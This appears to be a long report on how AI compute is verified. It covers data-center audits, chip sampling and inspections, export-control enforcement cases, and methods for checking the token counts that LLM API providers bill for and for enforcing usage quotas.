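The published tests cover individual components. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* has run as a Python simulation at about 39 million bits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center commonly carries 100 billion. Faster equipment for cleaning packet headers exists, but its builders assumed that one party would own and trust it. A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, according to the paper.

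Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared ways of tapping the networks in AI data centers. It is now investigating whether optical splitters leave enough light for the very fast links between AI chips. If they don't, taps may work only at the edge of the cluster. The company has also run experiments on wiping chips' memory, which Cankaya describes as early-stage work.

In May, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two nonprofits, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss these methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The designs next need to be tested by people trying to defeat them. Cankaya proposes having a red team try to run a sizable undeclared job on monitored chips and get the results out of the building.

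## Auditing records and inspecting data centers

Few of the devices described so far are ready to use, so for now most checks on reported compute depend on people reading records and visiting data centers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a "compute provisioning audit" of how much computing a cloud provider supplied to each customer. They presented it as a tool for the future because, as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access. The November rule on remote access has made that statement out of date. The operator of a data center with Chinese customers now needs something like this audit just to find out whether the data center is above 12 million TPP.

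### The audit, step by step

1. **Define the period and scope.** The auditor fixes the dates, the companies, the buildings and the definition of the figure. Under the November rule, the scope has to include any linked data centers. Heim and colleagues would also include a provider's own AI projects, so that it can't leave work out by calling it internal.
2. **Obtain the records.** These are the logs that show which customer had which chips, the invoices, and any readings of utilization or power. It is better for the auditor to export them from the provider's systems than to accept a spreadsheet. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) advises auditors to ask who supplied each document and what pressure that person was under.
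3. **Match customers to owners.** The auditor traces each customer to its ultimate parent and groups the accounts that belong together.
4. **Recompute the totals.** For work, this means applying the hardware formula to each customer. If the provider didn't measure utilization, Avellar and Grunewald allow a default value.
5. **Compare the totals with billed chip-hours.** Customers rarely pay for chips they didn't get, and providers rarely give chips away.
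6. **Sample the equipment.** The auditor checks whether the chips in the records are in the building and working.
7. **Resolve the discrepancies.** The provider explains each one, with evidence, and the auditor records what remains unexplained.

In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the cloud provider compiles the records, does the calculation and compares the result with its own bills. This is closer to a self-report with supporting documents, unless the auditor repeats the calculation from the original logs.

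Suppose the data center in the running example is in Malaysia and rents out its 12,000 chips. An auditor covering the 90 days might find this:

| Customer | Chips in the log | Chip-hours in the log | Chip-hours billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer (the declared run) | 10,000 | 21.6 million | 21.6 million |
| Malaysian bank | 600 | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Singaporean start-up | 400 | 0.9 million | 1.7 million |
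| Idle or under repair | 1,000 | 2.2 million | None |

The start-up paid for 800 chips, but the log shows it using 400. The provider may say that the start-up reserved all 800 but used only half, and power readings from the idle chips could support this. If they do, they are enough to establish how much work the start-up did.

But suppose the start-up's parent company is headquartered in Shanghai. The November rule concerns the capacity a customer can access, and 800 H100s total 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold even if half of them sat idle. The explanation that clears the provider under one rule therefore seems to show that it violated the other.

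Totals can also hide large, short rentals. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for two weeks uses 336,000 chip-hours, which averages 156 chips over the quarter. The report of total FLOP that Avellar and Grunewald propose would make this customer look small, although it had 15.8 million TPP during the rental. To check the November rule, an auditor needs the largest number of chips that restricted customers held at the same time, so the log has to include start and end times.

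Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about large customers to catch those that split their work between providers. US banks share such information to detect fraud.

### How many chips to check

Nobody needs to look at all 12,000 chips. If 2 percent are missing and the auditor picks 150 at random, the sampling formula from the section on compute accounting gives:

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

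The auditor has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 240 missing chips. If only 24 were missing, the chance would fall to 26 percent, and the auditor would need to check about 1,400 chips to bring it back to 95 percent. If the auditor only wants to know whether the operator has moved 758 chips, the number that exceeds the US threshold, 46 random checks are enough.

The auditor has to sample chips individually and at random, rather than count every chip in a few servers. H100s usually sit eight to a server, so opening 19 servers would cover 152 chips, but an operator that sells hardware will probably sell whole servers. If 2 percent of the servers are gone, checking 19 gives only a 32 percent chance of noticing. The auditor also has to choose which positions to check, because staff who choose them can avoid the gaps.

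Checking a sample from the operator's list can only reveal listed chips that are missing from the building. If the building contains 12,000 chips and the operator lists only 10,000 of them, every chip on the list will be there. The auditor therefore also has to pick chips from the racks and look them up on the list. In this example, about one in six of the chips picked would be unlisted.

Somebody also has to have a list. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's records show how many chips an exporter shipped over time, not how many are at a site today, and that ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. (BIS did require them from data centers approved under its Validated End User program, along with reports twice a year.)

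### Why a serial number is weak evidence

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the allegations in the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, and many of the servers went on to China. When the manufacturer's compliance team came to audit the company in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed it non-working replicas. They allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas and used them for a later inspection by the US Commerce Department.

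One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). A co-founder of Super Micro denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The company is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three defendants.

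If the allegations are true, an inspector could have checked 150 serial numbers, or all of them, and found nothing wrong. The sampling formula assumes that the inspector recognizes every false item in the sample. Under that assumption, if the operator has replaced 2 percent of the chips with replicas, a sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one. If the inspector recognizes only one replica in ten, the chance drops to 26 percent.

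Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the labels for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment works. Confirming serial numbers through attestation takes longer, since the chip has to be running, but a replica can't sign a message. Attestation would also help with servers in storage, which delay-based location can't locate. The inspector could pick a few boxes and ask the staff to plug in the servers.

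Avellar and Grunewald also recommend that before a visit, inspectors get the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany them. They report that the indictment alleges one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

### Inspections, video and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald rated each method for how well it detects violations and how much access it needs. A "high" rating for effectiveness means that state-linked buyers, shell companies and smuggling brokers would all find the method difficult to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated buyer, company or broker could evade it. They based the ratings on their judgment and didn't test any of the methods. They described costs only in general terms.

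| Method | Cost | Access needed | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High, because of travel and staff time | Invasive | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Moderate, mostly for installation | Relatively invasive, during setup only | Medium |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Low | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Random return requests | No travel, but secure storage and trained staff | Relatively invasive | High |
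| Enhanced customer checks | Staff time or a screening service | Not invasive | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Auditor's fees and a reporting system | Not invasive | Medium |
| Compute provisioning audit | Staff time at the cloud provider | Relatively invasive | Medium |

The Super Micro case, in which the defendants allegedly staged replicas in a warehouse for inspectors to find, casts some doubt on the high rating for on-site inspection. The rating seems fair if the inspection includes working tests and attestation, but too generous if inspectors only count boxes and read labels.

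Fixed cameras have a long history in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material between visits. For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that identify themselves with a cryptographic certificate, each placed in view of another so that nobody can interfere with one unseen. In a video walkthrough, the data center's own staff carry the camera while the auditor tells them where to go. The main worry with both methods is that the video could be AI-generated. The auditor can make faking harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

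Random return requests would let BIS check chips without sending an inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or commercial office, where staff would check that each chip was genuine and send it back. Two days is enough time to fly a chip in from a neighboring country, so Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, whose records show where it collected the package.

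They argue that this would barely disturb data centers, because they already replace failed chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. At that rate, the data center in the running example would replace 54 chips a year, and asking it to return 150 more would nearly quadruple removals. The argument holds if BIS draws its 150 chips from a registry of a million, but then the site would receive only about two requests. Return requests are therefore better for estimating how much diversion occurs overall than for showing that a particular data center hasn't diverted chips.

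None of these methods covers a building that the inspectors don't know about. In the late 1980s, the IAEA's inspections in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons program. The agency has since relied on a much wider range of information about each country.

### Auditing the customer checks

A know-your-customer check usually means collecting a company's name, address, date of incorporation and financial statements. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add the company's owners and their shares, its directors, the intended use of the chips and the addresses where they will run. The seller would then screen all these names against US government lists of restricted parties.

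Screening against lists is not enough for the November rule, because a company with a Chinese parent can be restricted without appearing on any list. Commercial databases can trace ownership, but they rely on corporate records, and a newly formed shell company may have hardly any.

Customer checks also happen before a sale, while the rule covers later changes of use. The National Law Review notes that suppliers shipping without a license must now tell buyers that they need authorization to switch to a restricted use later. An auditor could ask to see that notice and ask what the data center has done since to keep its customer information up to date.

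In an audit of customer checks, an independent auditor reviews whether the company did them properly. The easiest way for a company to hide an inadequate check is to leave that customer out of the audit. To catch omissions, Avellar and Grunewald propose that a BIS system compare the reports it receives with export licenses and shipping records, and flag any large buyer without a report. This works for customers that buy chips. Customers that only rent them don't appear in shipping records, so a cloud provider's auditor would have to compare the customer reports with invoices instead.

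### Who should do the auditing

Government inspectors have legal powers and no commercial interest in the result, but there are very few of them. Grunewald reports in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still be too little.

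BIS has also struggled to use the staff it has. Its analysts use shipping data, licenses and intelligence to identify risky shipments, then tell officers abroad which ones to check (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). In May, the OIG, the department's inspector general, told BIS to strengthen its end-use checks for goods that might reach Russia and Belarus. In June, the OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong. Salehi (2026), in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*, expects stricter enforcement to follow, since agencies often react to such findings that way.

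Private auditors could do many more inspections. In the proposal that Grunewald describes, BIS would accredit audit firms, approve their plans and penalize those that didn't carry them out. Accounting firms and product-testing companies could apply for accreditation, and importers of certain goods would have to hire an accredited firm. By the proposal's estimate, 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting within six months that a random chip had been diverted, provided that larger sites got more visits. That is 840 inspections a year for every million chips, more than half the number BIS now does for all goods.

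Inspections would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. The data center in the running example would get about ten visits a year, for a total of $30,000. That is around $3,000 per visit, which looks low for inspections that involve foreign travel and attestation of working servers, though Grunewald expects competition to bring the cost down further. Even at ten times the price, inspections would cost very little compared with the value of the chips.

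A more serious problem is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor, so an audit firm that finds too many violations may lose customers. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) describes a more blatant conflict of interest alleged in the Super Micro indictment. One of the manufacturer's compliance auditors was allegedly away at entertainment paid for by the company under audit while a defendant supplied photos and videos of the staged servers. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself, rotating them and re-inspecting some of the sites they had passed. No system for accrediting these auditors exists yet.

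Chip makers and server makers know their products best and could spot a replica more easily than most accountants could. But they earn money from the sales they would be checking, and the people making those sales may have influence over the checks. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over alleged forged documents for server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the nine included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees.

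Cloud providers already hold the records, and Heim and colleagues think they could both check customers and cut off those that break the rules. This works badly when the provider has invested in the customer or is itself the developer being checked, and even an independent provider has a reason to avoid losing its largest customer. The most credible arrangement would probably have providers and manufacturers supply the evidence, private auditors test it, and government staff recheck a sample of the auditors' work.

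### Whistleblowers and interviews

A data center with 12,000 chips needs technicians, network engineers and accountants, and a large hidden project is hard to run without some of them noticing. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. All three have precedents and need no new technology. They could also reveal things missing from a known site's records, such as a second building.

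The chance that an insider reports a secret depends on how many people know it and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With five people, the chance that at least one reports is 23 percent, and with twenty it is 64 percent. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because an operator can choose loyal staff, divide up the work so that few of them understand it, or threaten them all at once. A government that is breaking a treaty can do this more effectively than a company.

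Baker and colleagues propose narrow, non-public channels for whistleblowers, so that an employee can report a violation to the verifier without publishing the company's secrets. Interviews can be useful even if nobody confesses, because an inspector could ask several technicians separately how many racks they maintain and compare their answers with one another and with the repair log. Baker and colleagues also suggest that improved lie detection could help, but warn that it could be abused.

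### What to do about a mismatch

Many mismatches have innocent explanations. If the billing month starts a day later than the audit period, 12,000 chips produce a difference of 288,000 chip-hours. Repairs are an even bigger source of innocent mismatches in inventories. If an honest operator replaces 0.45 percent of its chips in a year and forgets to update the list, a random check of 150 chips has a 49 percent chance of finding at least one wrong serial number. An auditor who treated every wrong number as a sign of smuggling would accuse about half of such operators.

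The response therefore has to get stricter in stages. The auditor might first ask for the repair order or the replacement chip's delivery note, which an honest operator should be able to find. If the operator can't produce either, checking a larger sample would show whether the problem is isolated. The next steps are attestation of the suspect chips and an unannounced visit, followed by a referral to the regulator, which can suspend further shipments or open an investigation. Deadlines agreed in advance make it harder for the operator to stall while it moves equipment.

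An operator can also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume that a refusal hides a violation, and that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation. Without such a rule, an operator with something serious to hide would do better to refuse than to let the inspectors in.

Audits expose customers' names, contracts and spending, which competitors would like to know. For most of the calculation, an auditor doesn't need the customers' code or data. The auditor can inspect ownership records at the provider's office, identify customers by code number in its working papers, and send the regulator only the totals and unresolved cases. Baker and colleagues want to limit verification to large-scale computing for similar reasons, and to require several parties to approve any enforcement action that the verification system itself can carry out.

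### Making misreporting unprofitable

Avellar and Grunewald accept that every method they describe is possible to evade, and count on the combined cost of evading several of them. For a company that cares only about money, misreporting stops being worthwhile when:

Probability of detection and punishment × penalty > gain from misreporting

Suppose an operator can gain $10 million by diverting chips. It faces a 10 percent chance of inspection, an inspection has a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion, and the authorities impose a penalty in half of the cases they detect. The operator's chance of being penalized is therefore 4.75 percent, so the penalty must exceed about $210 million to outweigh the expected gain. If inspection were certain, the threshold would be about $21 million.

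Raising the penalty is cheaper for a government than hiring inspectors, but a company can't pay more than it has. A fine of up to $1 million, as in California, also wouldn't deter a developer that stood to gain $10 million, even if detection and punishment were certain. Other penalties can be more severe. The main charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years in prison, and a data center that can no longer buy chips may soon lose its business.

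Deterrence depends on how likely operators think they are to be caught. According to Grunewald, some Chinese chip smugglers worry so little about US enforcement that they have described their work in interviews with American news outlets.

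## Checking token counts reported for model access

An API customer has only the provider's own token count to rely on, whereas an inspector can check whether a data center holds 12,000 chips.

### From a request to an invoice

A call to a model becomes a charge in five steps:

1. The provider adds formatting and any standing instructions to the customer's prompt. A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens. Tokenizers differ between models, so the same text can have different counts.
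2. If the provider can reuse cached results for the beginning of the prompt, it usually charges less for those tokens.
3. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The provider bills for this hidden text as output.
4. The provider returns the answer with a usage record, which gives the number of tokens of each kind.
5. The provider multiplies each number by its price, and the invoice adds up all the calls.

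*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reprints the usage record of a call in which OpenAI's o4-mini solved a math problem about a ship. The record lists 130 input tokens, none of them cached, and 2,950 output tokens, made up of 326 for the visible answer and 2,624 for hidden reasoning.

Suppose input costs $1 per million tokens and output costs $4. The call then costs about 1.2 cents, and 88 percent of that is for reasoning text the customer can't read. If the provider overstated the reasoning token count by 10 percent, the customer would pay about 0.1 cents more. Over a million such calls, that would add about $1,050 to a correct bill of $11,930.

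The hidden share can be even larger. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token in four OpenAI models of that period. Providers have a legitimate reason to hide the reasoning, since competitors could train their own models on it. Claude Opus 4 returned its full reasoning in encrypted form, so a customer could in principle save it and later ask a trusted auditor with the key to count the tokens.

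### Recounting the visible text

If the provider publishes its tokenizer, the customer can run it on the 326-token answer and compare the count with the reported one. The input is harder to recount because the customer may not know what the provider added to the prompt.

Even for the answer, the recount may not match the provider's count exactly. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "Damascus", which a model can write as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus") or as four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"). The customer sees the same word either way. A tokenizer gives only its standard way of splitting the text, and the model may occasionally have used another, so a small difference doesn't prove that the provider lied.

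Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging per character, since a given text has only one number of characters. They prove that only a price proportional to the number of characters removes the incentive to report a longer tokenization. A provider could keep its average profit margin by dividing its price per token by the average number of characters per token. At an average of four characters per token, $4 per million tokens becomes $1 per million characters. Charging per character works well for visible text, but customers can't count the characters of hidden reasoning, just as they can't count its tokens.

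A correct count can also include text that the customer didn't need. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* tests for this by sending each question twice, once as it is and once with a request that should lengthen the answer. If the provider has already made its answers longer, the request has much less effect. On four open models, the test detected 85 percent of manipulated services on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of honest ones. It also flagged seven of 15 real services, but those providers may not have been padding their bills, because the paper's definition of manipulation includes any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them.

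### A statistical test of the reported count

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, by Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, deals with the "Damascus" problem statistically. An auditor sends prompts to the provider and uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would use, on average, to write each answer. The auditor then updates a score, which starts at 1:

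New score = old score × (1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

The weight λ determines how much each answer affects the score. An honest provider's answers will sometimes be longer than expected and sometimes shorter, so its score does not tend to grow. The auditor flags the provider if the score exceeds 20. With a suitable λ, an honest provider has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching that score, however long the audit lasts.

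For one model, λ was 0.07. If the provider overstated every answer by exactly one token, the score would grow by 7 percent each time and pass 20 after 45 answers. With two extra tokens per answer, it would pass 20 after 23. Real answers vary, so detection can take longer.

The test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It flagged no honest provider in 150 runs for each of three models. But the researchers simulated all the providers, and the models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters. A flag doesn't show which calls the provider overbilled.

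The auditor needs the model's probabilities and the text that the provider billed for. If the model's weights are public, anyone can calculate the probabilities, and the test also works on answers and token counts that customers saved before the audit began. If the weights are secret, the provider has to give a trusted auditor access. The paper cites Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act as a precedent, but the passage it quotes gives market surveillance authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems, and only after other checks have failed, so a customer who disputes a chatbot bill probably couldn't rely on it.

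### Checking hidden reasoning without reading it

The method of Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, lets a third party check the count without seeing all the reasoning:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. Using a model chosen by the auditor, it converts each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It hashes the embeddings for every token, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains. It gives this final hash to the auditor.
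3. The auditor asks for the embeddings of a few random tokens and the hashes needed to recalculate the final one. If they match, those tokens belong to the sequence the provider committed to.
4. Two small neural networks judge whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This is meant to catch filler.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning is visible to users. The method detected up to 94.7 percent of padded responses when they added three fabricated tokens for every genuine one. Detection fell to 40.1 percent when the added tokens amounted to only a tenth of the original reasoning.

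Genuine reasoning can also look irrelevant, because models try approaches that fail before they find an answer. The network that compares blocks with answers misclassified 12 percent of genuine samples, and the one that compares tokens with blocks misclassified 17 percent. The auditor therefore checks more blocks if the first ones fail. If the whole response fails, the customer can ask the provider to justify the charge by disclosing the reasoning, which an honest provider would strongly prefer not to do.

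Repeated audits would help detect small overcharges. If a provider padded every response by a tenth and each audit had an independent 40 percent chance of catching it, five audits would have a 92 percent chance of catching it at least once. False alarms would accumulate too, so the auditor would have to compare the provider's failure rate with the rate for correctly reported responses. The method also needs the provider's cooperation at every step, and Sun and colleagues describe it as a deterrent.

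### Predicting how long the reasoning should be

PALACE, a system from Wang and colleagues, doesn't need most of this cooperation. It uses a small language model to predict the number of reasoning tokens from a question and its answer. A second program identifies the question's subject and selects a version of the model trained on that subject. The system flags the call if the reported count is too far from the prediction.

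Predictions based only on the lengths of the question and answer are poor. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, fewer than a third of them were within 25 percent of the true count. PALACE also uses the content, and the version built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave these results:

| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error per response | Error in the total for all responses |
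|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88% | 18% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 36% | 7% |
| Coding | 58% | 48% | 8% |
| Medicine | 60% | 34% | 17% |

PALACE's estimates are too imprecise to settle a dispute over one call. Even if PALACE had predicted exactly 2,624 tokens for the ship problem, a margin of 33 percent would have let the provider report almost 3,500. Checking the monthly total works better because many of the errors cancel out. An overcharge of 30 percent on a large volume of math questions would stand out against an error of 7 percent.

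These figures come from open models whose true reasoning length the researchers knew. To train PALACE for a commercial model, the provider would have to release samples of the model's hidden reasoning, and probably new samples whenever an update changed how long the model reasons.

### Tying the count to the computation

Such audits may discourage overcharging, but *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they cannot guarantee a correct bill when the provider supplies the evidence. The remedies it names are attestation of the serving software, cryptographic proofs and re-execution by a third party.

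An attested program can count the tokens and sign the total, as described earlier. For billing, the signed record must identify the request, or the provider could attach a genuine count from a long call to the bill for a short one. The record must also identify the previous state of the cache, or the provider could bill for processing text it had already stored. The attested program should also include the provider's standing instructions. Attestation can confirm that a model generated 2,624 reasoning tokens, but not that the task required that many.

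The overhead of attesting a full commercial service is still unclear. Du and colleagues found that signing a receipt with a protected key took only 0.23 milliseconds longer than with an ordinary one. They measured this on a laptop, without running a model in the protected environment.

A proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware but is far too expensive for ordinary calls. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the zkLLM system mentioned earlier would need about 20 minutes for a call the size of the ship problem. Even on a single chip rented at $2 an hour, the proof would cost 67 cents to check a bill of 1.2 cents.

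Du and colleagues have a much faster proof, which takes 148 milliseconds per call to produce and 15 milliseconds to check. But it covers only the accounting, including whether the charge follows from the recorded counts, and doesn't show that a model generated the tokens.

Re-execution looks the cheapest of the three. The third party already has the output, so it can process all the tokens together instead of generating them one at a time, which is usually much faster. Re-running one call in a hundred should therefore add less than 1 percent to the cost of serving the model. If 5 percent of calls had false counts, a random sample of 59 calls would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. As with re-running training segments, the third party has to allow for small rounding differences. The bigger obstacle is that it needs the model's weights and hidden reasoning, which the provider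 wants to protect. For open-weight models, only the reasoning and the customer's prompts would still need protection.

### Bills that pass through a broker

A reseller that forwards calls to the model owner's API can't easily under-report its usage to the owner, because the owner runs the model and counts the tokens itself. The reseller's customers are more exposed to misreporting. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* cites an audit that found billing deviations of up to 62.8 percent at commercial gateways, which pass calls on to other companies' models.

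Du and colleagues designed TokenProv to audit bills for model calls made through a broker. The customer signs a policy that limits the models, calls, tokens and spending. Each time a call moves from the agent software to the broker, or from the broker to the provider, both sides sign a record of the handoff. The provider signs a receipt for every call it accepts, even if the call fails later. An auditor then checks that each accepted call has exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. If the broker leaves a receipt out, anyone who kept the signed handoff record can show that the call took place.

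The provider can postpone the proofs to save time. Its receipt commits it to the details of the call before the provider knows whether the auditor will pick that request. If the auditor picks a tenth of all requests, making and checking the proofs takes an average of 0.12 seconds of computing per eight-call request.

In tests on five models with up to 14 billion parameters, TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing while a request was running. It rejected all 1,600 attempts to submit a false bill. A simpler system that checked only each record's signature accepted the first false bill in all 100 trials. A third system, which also compared the records with each other, did as well as TokenProv and was slightly faster, so most of the protection against this kind of fraud seems to come from comparing the records.

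Collusion is harder to detect. When the broker and provider colluded, a signed handoff kept by the agent software exposed the collusion in all 500 trials. But when the agent software and broker colluded to hide a call, the audit accepted all 500 bills. A customer that runs its own agent software is therefore better protected than one that gets the software from the broker.

### When a licensee runs the model itself

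All these audits are designed to detect providers that overcharge. A licensee that pays the model's owner per token has the opposite incentive, which is to underreport usage. The owner can't rule this out by querying the licensee's service, because the licensee could count all of the owner's calls accurately and still leave other customers out of its report.

How a token count can be checked depends largely on who records the usage. When a model's owner sells access through a cloud marketplace and the cloud company runs the model, the cloud company counts the tokens and the owner relies on its statement. If the customer runs the software on machines rented from the cloud company, the marketplace can charge by the hour using its own rental records, or accept usage figures that the software sends. If a licensee runs the model on its own servers, its logs may be the only direct record of usage.

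A fee can therefore use a unit that is easier to check than tokens:

| Basis of the fee | Records the owner can ask for | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Request logs, customer invoices | Calls missing from both, and internal use that nobody invoices |
| Chip-hours | Cloud invoices, scheduler logs | Chips that the licensee owns or rents elsewhere |
| Share of revenue | Invoices, bank records, audited accounts | Free use, and bundles that include other products |
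| Flat fee | The contract | Nothing about volume, since the fee doesn't depend on it |

The owner needs a contractual right to see these records, and the contract should require the licensee to keep them long enough for an audit. It should also specify whether tests, failed calls and use by the licensee's own staff count.

### Comparing tokens with chip-hours

Suppose the operator in the running example licenses a model and serves it on the 2,000 chips outside the declared training run. Over 90 days, they supply 4.32 million chip-hours. If each chip can generate at most 2,000 tokens per second when serving many customers at once, the ceiling is:

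4.32 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000 tokens per second ≈ 31 trillion tokens

The chips could not have generated 40 trillion tokens, so the ceiling can expose a provider that overbills by reporting that many. It is weaker evidence against a licensee that reports too little. If the operator reports 6 trillion output tokens, the owner learns only that the chips could have generated up to 25 trillion more.

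The operator could make its report look more complete by understating the throughput. If it claimed 500 tokens per second, the ceiling would fall to 7.8 trillion, and the reported 6 trillion would appear to use most of the data center's capacity. The owner should therefore measure the throughput itself, by running its model on the same type of chip with texts of similar length.

It also has to include the input. Chips can process input faster than they generate output, because they handle many input tokens at once, but it still takes time:

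Chip-seconds needed = input tokens ÷ input rate + output tokens ÷ output rate

Suppose the customers sent 30 trillion input tokens and the chips can process 6,000 of them per second. The input takes 5 billion chip-seconds and the output 3 billion, out of 15.6 billion available. The reported work therefore explains 51 percent of the chips' time, while the output alone explained only 19. (Cached input needs very little computation, so the owner should leave it out of this formula.)

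The remaining 49 percent may have an innocent explanation. Demand falls at night, and a chip serving only a few customers at a time generates far fewer tokens per second than a fully loaded one. Power readings can help distinguish idle chips from busy ones, but not fully loaded chips from half-loaded ones.

The owner can also check the reported tokens against the operator's costs. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2,000 chips cost $8.6 million over the 90 days. If the reported tokens would have earned only $6 million at the operator's published prices, the owner should ask why the operator kept so many chips running. A start-up might accept such a loss to attract customers, but it should be able to show the loss in its accounts.

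Customer invoices can set a minimum for the true count. If they add up to 9 trillion output tokens and the operator reported 6 trillion, the operator has to explain a gap of at least 3 trillion. The auditor can ask a random sample of customers to confirm what they paid for, but if the operator supplies the customer list, it may leave out the same customers it left out of its report.

To test for omitted customers, the owner can buy tokens from the operator under other names and check whether those calls appear in the logs. If the operator omits a random fifth of its accounts, a test with ten accounts has an 89 percent chance of including at least one that was omitted. The test works only if the operator sells to the public and doesn't recognize the buyer. It can't reveal use inside the operator's own company, for which the owner has to rely on the logs and the chip-hours.

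## Enforcing quotas when the client may under-report

A licensee can leave customers out of its usage statement because it runs the model and keeps the logs. If the model's owner ran the model instead, the owner could count every token before sending it and wouldn't need the licensee's statement. To enforce a quota, a provider should therefore count usage where it releases the resource rather than rely on the client's reports. An API provider can do this at the gateway, the program that receives each request and either passes it to the model or rejects it. A provider that rents out chips can do it at the scheduler that assigns them.

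A dishonest client then gains nothing by reporting too little. It can still try to exceed its quota by sending many requests at once or opening extra accounts. If it runs the model offline, it can also tamper with the counter.

### Limiting the rate of use

Most API limits restrict how fast a customer can use a model. Anthropic's *Rate limits* names the usual method, the token bucket. (The name comes from networking, where a token is a permit to send something.) The bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full, every use takes permits out, and the gateway refuses requests when too few are left:

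Available now = the smaller of (bucket size) and (amount left after the last request + refill rate × time since then)

Suppose a customer may use 60,000 tokens per minute and the bucket holds 60,000. It refills by 1,000 per second, so a customer that empties it and waits ten seconds can use another 10,000. A simpler counter that resets every minute would let the customer use 60,000 tokens in the last second of one minute and another 60,000 in the first second of the next. The bucket would allow about 61,000 over the same two seconds.

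A rate limit alone enforces a total poorly. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is 400,000 output tokens per minute, which allows about 17 billion in 30 days. Anthropic therefore also caps monthly spending, starting at $500 on its lowest standard tier. A customer that reaches the cap gets no more answers until the next month unless it obtains a higher limit.

The limit also has to define which tokens count toward it. Anthropic doesn't count input tokens that it reads from a cache, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute can process 10 million if 80 percent of them come from the cache.

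### Reserving tokens before the model answers

Suppose a customer has used 950,000 of its 1,000,000 tokens and sends ten requests at the same moment, each of which could use up to 20,000. If the gateway counts tokens only after each answer, it sees 50,000 tokens left and admits all ten. The total could reach:

950,000 + 10 × 20,000 = 1,150,000 tokens

The gateway can prevent this by reserving the maximum first and settling afterwards:

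1. It adds the length of the input to the longest output that the request allows.
2. If the sum is more than the customer has left, it refuses the request. Otherwise it sets that amount aside.
3. The model answers and stops at the maximum.
4. The gateway replaces the reservation with the actual count and frees the rest.

Here the gateway admits two requests, which together reserve 40,000 tokens, and refuses the other eight. If the two answers use 6,000 tokens each, the gateway frees 28,000. The customer then has 38,000 tokens left and can send one more request of the same size.

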